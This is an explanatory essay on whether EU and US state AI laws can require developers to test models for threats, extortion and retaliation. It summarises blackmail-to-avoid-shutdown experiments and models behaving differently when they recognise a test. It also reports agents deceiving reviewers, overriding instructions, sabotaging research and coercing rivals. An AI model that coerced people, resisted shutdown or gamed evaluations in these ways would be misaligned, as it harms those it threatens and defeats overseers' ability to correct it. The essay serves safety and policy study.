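# Legal grounds for requiring tests of coercion and threat-making by AI models

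## What a coercion test is, and what it means for a law to require one

A coercion test is a structured trial of whether an AI model makes threats. The tester puts the model in a situation where a threat would help it reach some goal, gives it the means to make one, and records what it does. Such tests mainly concern AI agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, run programs and sometimes spend money. Agents have already turned to extortion in fictional companies that researchers set up for experiments, as Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko recount in *Instrumental Choices* (2026). No provision of the European Union's AI Act, or of the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, names a test for threats, extortion or retaliation. A regulator who wanted to require one would have to rely on broader wording. Whether that can work depends partly on the wording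 and partly on what the test measures.

### Threats, coercion and their neighbours

To threaten someone is to say that you will make them worse off unless they do what you demand. Whether they would be worse off depends on the baseline for comparison, a problem that Kiener's *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces back to the philosopher Robert Nozick. The baseline could be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. An AI agent that refuses to finish a tenant's benefit claim until she gives it a five-star rating is making a threat if she could count on its help, and something closer to an offer if she could not. The two baselines often give the same result, as when a robber demands your money or your life, but anyone who scores transcripts of AI behaviour will meet cases where they differ.

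Coercion is getting someone to act by threat or force. Kiener reports that most theorists don't count a failed threat as coercion, because the victim did not give way. Others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Testers need this broader definition, because a blackmail email shows what the model will do even if the recipient ignores it. Theorists also disagree about whether coercion has to be wrongful. A police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him on some accounts but not others. The same question arises, in a milder form, when a billing agent warns that it will close an unpaid account. A test should count only wrongful threats, because one that counted every such warning would fail any agent that sends payment reminders.

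Extortion is the crime of obtaining something of value through wrongful threats, and blackmail is the form that threatens to reveal a secret. The act threatened in blackmail may itself be lawful. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be legitimate, but tying the report to that demand is not. A coercion test should therefore score an agent that reports a fraud differently from one that offers to keep quiet about it for a price.

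Retaliation is harming someone for what they did, with or without an earlier threat. Spite depends on motive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. The paper describes vengefulness as a desire to harm wrongdoers for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, such as deterring a repeat. A test records what an agent does, so it can show that the agent retaliated, but showing that it did so out of spite also requires evidence about motive. The Center lists good tests for spite among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

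Coercion also differs from persuasion and deception in that it works by changing the consequences of refusal. In one setting from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent has written code with a security flaw and needs a reviewing agent's approval. If the coding agent argues that the release is urgent and that a fix can follow next week, that is persuasion. If it says that the security team has cleared the code, when no such team has looked at it, that is deception. If it threatens to report the reviewer for holding up the release unless the code passes, that is coercion, because the reviewer has learned nothing new about the code and only the consequences of rejecting it have changed. In practice, these tactics can occur together. Of the conversations in which Smith and colleagues told an agent to coerce, 42% also contained a false claim.

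It is less clear whether manipulation includes threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers often describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, which would exclude threats. But the same article's examples include emotional blackmail, in which a man makes clear that he will withdraw his friendship if he does not get his way, and one family of theories treats manipulation as a kind of pressure. European rules on AI use the word "manipulation", so this uncertainty has legal consequences.

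### Capability and propensity

A coercion test has to show whether a model makes threats that nobody asked for. Almost any capable model can write a threat on request, and it will usually write a ransom note for a novelist, which is no cause for alarm. Researchers distinguish capability, what a model can do when it tries or is made to try, from propensity, what it tends to do unprompted in a given situation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a related distinction on its Alignment Science Blog between harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. A coercion test is mainly meant to detect an agent that extorts money from a shopkeeper when its owner asked only for higher profits, rather than one that does so on a criminal's orders, which is harmful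 compliance.

Evidence that a model can coerce differs from evidence that it tends to. Smith and colleagues instructed their agents to coerce. In the settings where an agent sought an overseer's approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every conversation. Across all settings, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The gap is very unlikely to be one of skill, since Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused the instruction. The figures therefore reflect both ability and willingness to obey, and they don't measure how often any of these models would threaten someone without being told to.

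*Instrumental Choices* is a better example of a propensity test, though it tests for forbidden shortcuts rather than threats. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven computing jobs, such as saving the results of a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, for instance disabling the shutdown controls. Company policy usually forbade the shortcut, and the prompt never told the model to take it. The experimenters varied the conditions one at a time. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, and blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. A propensity is therefore a rate under stated conditions, which someone has to choose.

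The science of such measurement is young. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that most existing indicators of propensity merely aggregate a bias or tendency, and it proposes a mathematical model to replace them. Its benchmarks cover risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) followed with scoring rubrics and test items for further research. Methods that work for colour preference may not carry over easily to threat-making.

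### Four behaviours to test for

A law that reaches one kind of coercive behaviour may miss another, so it helps to have fixed cases to try the wording against.

The best-known coercion test is shutdown blackmail. An AI agent that handles a company's email learns that a manager plans to switch it off on Friday, and finds in her inbox that she is secretly applying for a job with a competitor. It writes to her, threatening to reveal the application to her employer unless she drops the plan.

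An AI agent can commit extortion for gain even when nothing threatens the agent itself. Suppose an agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant chain has orders to cut costs. It finds photographs of rats in a supplier's warehouse and tells the supplier it will send them to a newspaper unless the price falls by a fifth. Plenty of bad conduct in pursuit of profit is not extortion. For example, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while running a simulated vending business, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), but this was deception without a threat.

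Retaliation without a demand consists only of the harm. For example, a customer complains about an agent's work and wins a refund, and the agent then sends the customer's private messages to his employer without asking him for anything.

The nearest real case is less clear-cut. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched his background and published an attack on his character, as The Decoder reported in *An AI agent got its code rejected*. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which is a demand of sorts. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that an operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

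The last category is threats between AI systems. For example, two agents act for rival shopkeepers, Alice and Bob. Alice's agent says it will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's shop unless Bob's agent leaves the local market.

In this example, adapted from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), people bear the losses even though only machines are talking. If Bob's agent gives in, Bob loses a market. If it refuses and the advertisements run, Alice loses $100, Bob's trade suffers, and neither gains anything. Something similar has reportedly happened in simulation. Third-party notes on an Anthropic document, under the title *Andon Labs*, describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that made a competing vending business dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate prices. This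 evidence is second-hand, and the agents had been told that only the most profitable of them would keep running, so the case also involves some self-preservation.

### Why anyone wants such tests

The plainest reason to test is that AI agents already act on real people. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that, in 10 runs of its cybersecurity tests, agents had taken unsanctioned action against people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious incident, as Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026), an Anthropic model invented several identities to get malicious code approved in a public software project. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and it had tested the models with lowered safeguards and open internet access. The model also used deception rather than threats. Still, if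 an agent will invent identities to get past a reviewer, there is good reason to check whether it would also threaten the reviewer. Shambaugh's experience suggests that current models can already cause such harm. He argues that, whoever or whatever directed the attack on him, personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace.

Some researchers on conflict between AI systems argue that threats would do far more damage if they came from systems much more powerful than the shopkeepers' agents. A threat works only if the target believes it, so an agent that makes threats has a reason to carry some of them out, and each one it carries out destroys something. A threatener also picks whatever its target most wants to avoid, so if the target cares about suffering, the threatener has a reason to threaten to cause it. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that spite would make this worse,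 because a spiteful agent loses less from a ruinous conflict and gains more from winning. These arguments are theoretical and assume that powerful systems with opposed goals fail to reach a settlement, and the Center is not confident that anyone can make a misaligned system less spiteful. But they explain why some people want to measure threat-making now, in agents whose threats are mostly petty.

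### How firmly a law can require a test

These laws rely on a few defined terms. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task, and the EU uses the amount of computation in its training as a marker. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the threshold is 10^23 arithmetic operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. In the American state laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains models with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" one also has yearly revenue above $500 million. A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that spells out how to meet a general legal duty. The EU published one in July 2025, and regulators will assume that a company which follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET. Companies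 may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that would, in some circumstances, blackmail the manager who plans to switch it off. A law could affect that release to four different degrees.

The strongest law explicitly requires developers to test whether their models make threats. A developer that skips the test breaks the law, however its model behaves. A law can also require developers to assess a risk, such as loss of human control, without specifying the test. The developer must then run the test only if a proper assessment of that risk would include it. If the developer argues that it would not, someone has to decide whether the developer is right.

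A duty to disclose requires less. The developer publishes whichever tests it chose to run, and if none of them involved threats, it can satisfy the law by saying so honestly. Readers may notice the gap and complain, which puts some pressure on the developer, but nobody can order the missing test. A duty to report harm afterwards is the weakest way to get a test done. The authority learns of the problem only after the model has blackmailed a real manager, and only if she told someone and the message was traced to the model.

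This ranking compares the duties only by what their text requires. A duty that names a specific risk but that no regulator enforces may have less effect than a disclosure rule backed by fines. One duty can also strengthen another. After one well-documented incident report of blackmail, a developer will find it harder to argue that its risk assessment can leave blackmail out.

What a particular law can do depends on the answers to five questions. First, whom does it bind? MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing, and a law that binds only the companies that train models would not apply to that operator. Second, which words could be read to require the test? Such wording is a legal hook, and it may be as short as a single noun in a list of risks. Third, which of the four behaviours do those words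 cover? A clause on extortion, for instance, requires a demand for something of value, so it does not cover pure retaliation, which involves no demand. Fourth, how strong is the duty, from a named test at the strongest to a report after the fact at the weakest? Fifth, who judges whether the developer has met it: the developer itself, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court? The choice of judge matters because a phrase broad enough to include a coercion test is usually broad enough for a developer to interpret as not requiring one.

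## The blackmail experiments and what later tests found

The shutdown-blackmail test comes from one company, Anthropic, which described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. In one group of tests, Anthropic made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

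The testers had arranged the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Given other options, it strongly preferred to email pleas to the decision-makers. Anthropic judged that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, and that they did not reflect how the model behaved in ordinary use.

### The 2025 study

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the scenario to 16 models from several developers. The agent, Alex, handles email at a fictional firm, Summit Bridge, and has a standing goal of serving American interests. It reads that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody tells it to blackmail him. In a message reproduced in heise online's *Study*, a Claude model threatened that the board and others would receive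 detailed documentation of the affair if the removal went ahead, and said the information would stay confidential if Kyle called it off.

The researchers counted a run as blackmail only if a language model judge classified the output as blackmail and a program found a message to the right address containing threatening words. A run in which the model only considered blackmail in its reasoning therefore did not count.

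The researchers ran each model 100 times. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates come from a text-only version of the test, according to The Decoder, and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's own models. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, an aggregator's summary, gives far lower rates of 9% for OpenAI's o3, 1% for its o4-mini and 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but these come from adapted versions of the scenario, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

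The study varied two sources of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new direction. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch wrote that either was enough to cause misconduct. Misconduct here includes leaking confidential files to a competitor, which the study tested in a separate scenario. When the researchers removed both pressures, the misconduct nearly disappeared. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

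In a further trial, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real or a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The difference could mean that the model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, in which case tests understate the danger. It could also have another cause, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to call a run a test may also have made blackmail less likely in that run. Both rates are also well below the 96% recorded without this instruction, which suggests that the instruction itself changed the model's behaviour.

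### Objections and the authors' reply

Lynch wrote that he tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone, and that he was then shocked to find the same prompts worked on other companies' models. A critic can take the hundreds of prompts as evidence that the researchers decided on blackmail in advance and kept changing the prompts until a model produced it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a detailed version of this criticism. It comes from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had unknowingly cued their animals and then reported the most impressive anecdotes. The paper argues that the blackmail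 scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

Summerfield and colleagues also objected to the study's description of models as willing to take harmful actions intentionally, which implies stable beliefs and desires. They preferred to compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. They added that a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look alarming. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may be inconsistent about which it recommends, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

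The dessert comparison doesn't work as well for blackmail as for some of the other experiments they discuss. If an agent sends a real executive a real threat, the executive is harmed whether the agent meant it or was playing a part. Their complaint that many studies lack control conditions is also weaker here, because Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario without either pressure. The objection about frequency is much harder to answer.

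The researchers agreed that their blackmail scenarios were unrealistic and said they had never meant to estimate how often models blackmail people in practice. They wanted an existence proof, a demonstration that in at least one situation a model resorts to blackmail without being told to. Developers train models not to behave like this even in far-fetched situations, so in the researchers' view a single clear failure shows that the training is incomplete. They described the work as one step in a longer search for the most realistic setting that still produces misconduct. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team also gave a more political motive, telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026).

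Both sides can be right, since neither claims that anyone should expect a deployed agent to blackmail at a rate of 96%. They differ mainly over how worrying it is that the behaviour can happen at all. One critic's informal rewrite of the scenario suggests that the rate depends heavily on details. With more professional characters and a more ordinary reason for the replacement, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, although it often leaked the affair to other employees. When the critic also deleted an instruction to consider what the agent's situation meant for its goals, the model showed no self-preserving behaviour in any of the ten runs of one version. But it still resorted to blackmail when the same instruction was deleted from the original scenario. A better experiment therefore wouldn't have found a single blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.

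### How Anthropic brought the rate down

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on this evaluation, so the 2025 rates don't apply to the company's newer models. A longer technical account with the same title, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), explains how the company reached that score.

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no tools for the model to use. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model placed in charge of an email account therefore had little relevant training to draw on, so it fell back on what it had absorbed from internet text, including science fiction. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging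 cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This explanation is similar to the critics' comparison with an actor, but a model that mistakes a real inbox for part of a story could still send a real threat.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test. The average misconduct rate across three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI reasoned openly about its values before declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. Reading the reasons for good conduct evidently affected the model more than seeing the conduct itself.

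A third set of examples looked nothing like the test. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how it wants the model to behave. This set worked as well as the large one with 1/28 as much text. The result depended on the careful answers. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, and when they skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

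They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AI characters behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing safety exercises helped too, even when the tools were useless for the task.

### Whether the improvement carries over

A developer can lower a model's test score by training it on scenarios like those in the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on scenarios built like the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had the broader training. The improvement therefore carried over better when the training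 looked less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat a score of zero as a guarantee, and acknowledge that their methods cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

Models have also learned to recognise the scenario. Anthropic withheld the full results for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes from the Haiku 4.5 system card, in a passage that Willison reproduces. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic's run of perfect scores of zero begins with Haiku 4.5, so the company had itself declined to rely on the first of them.

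Researchers can sometimes find the patterns of activity inside a model that accompany a concept, and suppress them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that patterns linked to fake or suspicious content became active when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns, misconduct rose in some cases. In a later experiment, suppression cut the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

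That is about 7%, though with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%. A fully convincing scenario might produce a different rate, because interfering with a model's internals may disturb more than its suspicion. But the experiment shows that a score of zero can depend on the model recognising the test. The rate also remained far below Claude Opus 4's 96%.

Outside researchers have found the original scenario too easy for newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used it and the same study's corporate-espionage scenario to test a prompting method intended to improve ethical reasoning. In the espionage scenario, models from several companies clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, they refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. Because there was almost no misconduct to reduce, the experiment could not show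 whether the method worked. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios with 14 models. They used an AI auditor that plays out a simulated job with the model under test, then repeated the most telling scenarios 20 times per model. Their four main case studies cover secret sabotage of a research project, help with fraud, deliberate mislabelling of data and coaching an employee to leak information. None measures threats, but some of the results bear on whether better blackmail scores mean better conduct generally. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its instructions in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, since 20 runs is a small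 sample and they had developed the scenarios against particular models.

Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the blackmail test. In one simulation, it worked at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a published safety result was misleading. After managers told it to drop the matter, it gave a frightened junior researcher evidence, told her what she could do with it and helped her word a message to outsiders. It threatened nobody and repeatedly told her that it would not make her act. Training that removes blackmail can evidently leave an agent willing to pursue its aims through people in other ways.

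In the study's closest case to coercion, a board member with bad intentions asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help win a colleague's vote on an executive's pay, then asked for confidential material about the colleague. The model found a restricted personnel file on an undisclosed relationship and drafted a message that would look innocent to others but remind him of what she knew. It also noted that the message was deniable. The case shows harmful compliance rather than a propensity to threaten people unprompted. It also shows a weakness in the scoring used in 2025, because a program that searches for threatening words could easily miss a threat written without them.

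Broader assessments of Anthropic's recent models have not improved in step with the blackmail score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those later models, reports that by the time of Mythos 5.1 the company rated alignment risk as low rather than very low. The review also lists cooperation with misuse as a relative weakness, the same failing Gemini showed in the boardroom scenario. A higher risk rating doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour, since a more capable model can do more damage with the same tendencies.

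### Retaliation, spite and threats in bargaining

Researchers have studied shutdown blackmail far more closely than the other three behaviours. The closest evidence on extortion for gain comes from simulated vending businesses. In one, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies. That simulation was designed to test business skill, not to measure how often models use extortion.

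Several tests measure harm without a demand, but they don't measure retaliation. In one scenario from the 2025 study, the agent could cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. A scenario in Anthropic's later set gave the model a chance to frame someone for financial crimes. In the first scenario, the death would help the agent avoid replacement, so a model that cancels the alert may be removing an obstacle rather than punishing anyone. To test for retaliation, an experimenter would have to set up a scenario in which the agent is wronged and then has a chance to do harm that brings it no benefit.

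The attack on Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer who rejected an AI agent's code, seems a natural model for such a test. Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario inspired by it, but made it another test of self-preservation instead of a test of how an agent responds to rejection. In their version, the agent's operator asks it to wind up its work and shut down, and the misconduct they report is Gemini's attempt to preserve itself.

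Experiments with simple games come closer. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2023), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. After its partner cheated once, GPT-4 refused to cooperate for the rest of the game. It became more forgiving when told that its partner sometimes made mistakes. This is a kind of retaliation, but GPT-4 is now a very old model, and refusing to cooperate in a game is much milder than sending a customer's private messages to his employer. Refusing also protected GPT-4 from being cheated again, so the result is not evidence of spite, and researchers still lack a good test for spite.

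There seems to be no published figure for how often a current model, bargaining on a shopkeeper's behalf, would threaten the other side without being told to. Most work on threats between AI systems addresses other questions. Smith and colleagues instructed their agents to coerce. Oesterheld and colleagues trained and prompted agents to respond to threats in ways that limit the damage if someone carries them out. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, published a survey of multi-agent risks in 2025 that discusses coercion and extortion but doesn't test models for them.

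## Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 comes closer than any other part of the AI Act to requiring a coercion test. It applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It doesn't mention threats, so these companies have to test for them only if coercion is a "systemic risk" under the Act's definition.

### What the article requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To identify and mitigate systemic risks, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

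The 2025 blackmail study would count as adversarial testing, since Lynch tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone. The word "standardised" gives a reluctant developer only a weak argument against such testing. The developer might say that it has no protocol to follow, because researchers have not agreed on a standard one for coercion and newer models often recognise the best-known scenario. But the duty in Article 55(1)(b) does not depend on a standard test. If coercion is a systemic risk, the developer has to assess it somehow, and it is hard to see how it could find out whether an agent makes threats without putting the agent in situations where it might.

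The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, but did not change Article 55, the definition of systemic risk, or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### Whether coercion is a systemic risk

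Article 3(65) of the final text (Council of the EU, 2024) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products.

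Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The examples of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The recital also mentions unintended problems in keeping a model under control and aligned with human intent, which fairly describes an agent that blackmails its manager to avoid being shut down. It adds that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach.

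Making threats unprompted is a propensity, so a developer that wanted to avoid testing would probably argue first that coercion has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The reply is that the definition concerns risks that arise from capabilities, and a risk need not itself be a capability. A tendency to threaten people does little harm in a model that can only chat, but it becomes dangerous in an agent that can run an inbox, identify an executive's affair as leverage against a shutdown planned for five o'clock, and write to the right address.

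A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that the risk does not look specific to the strongest models if weaker ones also blackmail people. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, blackmailed the executive as often as Claude Opus 4 did, and both are now well behind the most advanced models. However, recital 110 also lists harmful bias and disinformation, which much weaker models can produce, so "specific to" can hardly mean "found only in". A more sensible reading is that high-impact capabilities must make the risk substantially worse. Coercion probably meets that condition, because a more capable agent can find leverage in scattered records, and it can word a threat so that only the victim recognises it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the boardroom simulation. The EU's courts have yet to interpret "specific to".

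The developer's other main argument is that blackmailing one manager is a crime but does not have a significant impact on the Union market. This is true of any single case, but a model can run in millions of sessions. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose that agents built on one model carry out 100 million tasks a month in Europe and make a serious threat in one task in a million. They would threaten 100 people a month, but an experiment with 100 runs would almost certainly not detect such a low rate. It is debatable whether 100 victims a month is significant in a market of about 450 million people.

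Extortion for gain would at least affect the market directly. If many restaurants used purchasing agents that extorted discounts, suppliers would lose income, and buyers that negotiated honestly would pay more than their competitors. The stronger claim about shutdown blackmail is that it harms fundamental rights, since a threat to reveal someone's affair or job application attacks their private life. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission includes loss of control and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

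Shutdown blackmail fits the condition about spreading better than extortion for gain does. Agents built on the same model are likely to share some of its tendencies, and retiring the model gives them all the same reason to act. If the developer announces a shutdown date, thousands of agents could find the news in their inboxes the same morning, each with access to a different company's secrets. Orders to cut costs are also common, but they don't reach every agent at once. Recital 110 describes a similar pattern, in which one event sets off a chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community.

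Nobody knows how often agents make threats in ordinary use, and Anthropic's newer models score zero on the original blackmail test. A developer could therefore accept that coercion might be a systemic risk but argue that its own model almost never coerces anyone. But the developer would need evidence for that claim about probability. The better reading is that Article 55 requires developers to assess shutdown blackmail in models that people will use as agents. The case for requiring them to assess extortion for gain is weaker, because it depends more on how many victims there would be.

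The definition depends on effects, so it does not matter whether the agent makes a demand. An agent that sends a customer's private messages to his employer in revenge harms his private life, whether or not it first tries to blackmail him. For the same reason, a threat from one AI system to another matters only if it harms people or markets.

The duty to report incidents may cover cases too small to be systemic. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and sets no minimum scale. An agent that leaks a customer's private messages may well breach data-protection law, so even one leak could be reportable.

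### How the Commission can enforce the duty

The AI Office has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these powers as requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

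According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 and will use its formal powers when these are not enough. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model.

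Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" that the risk is systemic. It can also restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. But its power to demand steps towards compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The Commission therefore has no clear power to order a provider to run a coercion test under Article 55. It could fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or the provider could offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

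The Omnibus added some powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can now enter such a company's premises in the EU, question its staff and impose daily penalties. These powers could cover an email agent sold by the developer of its underlying model. However, they are for enforcing the Act's requirements for AI systems, not Article 55, which applies to models.

### The first information requests

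The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal-analysis site Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late for the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received them.

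One set of questions covered training data and copyright. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which was slightly misleading. Under the Omnibus, companies do not have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, but Article 91 has no such exception for models, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

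The Commission did not at first name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In an October interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, which she did not identify. She also said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, which suggests that coercion is not one of the Commission's top priorities.

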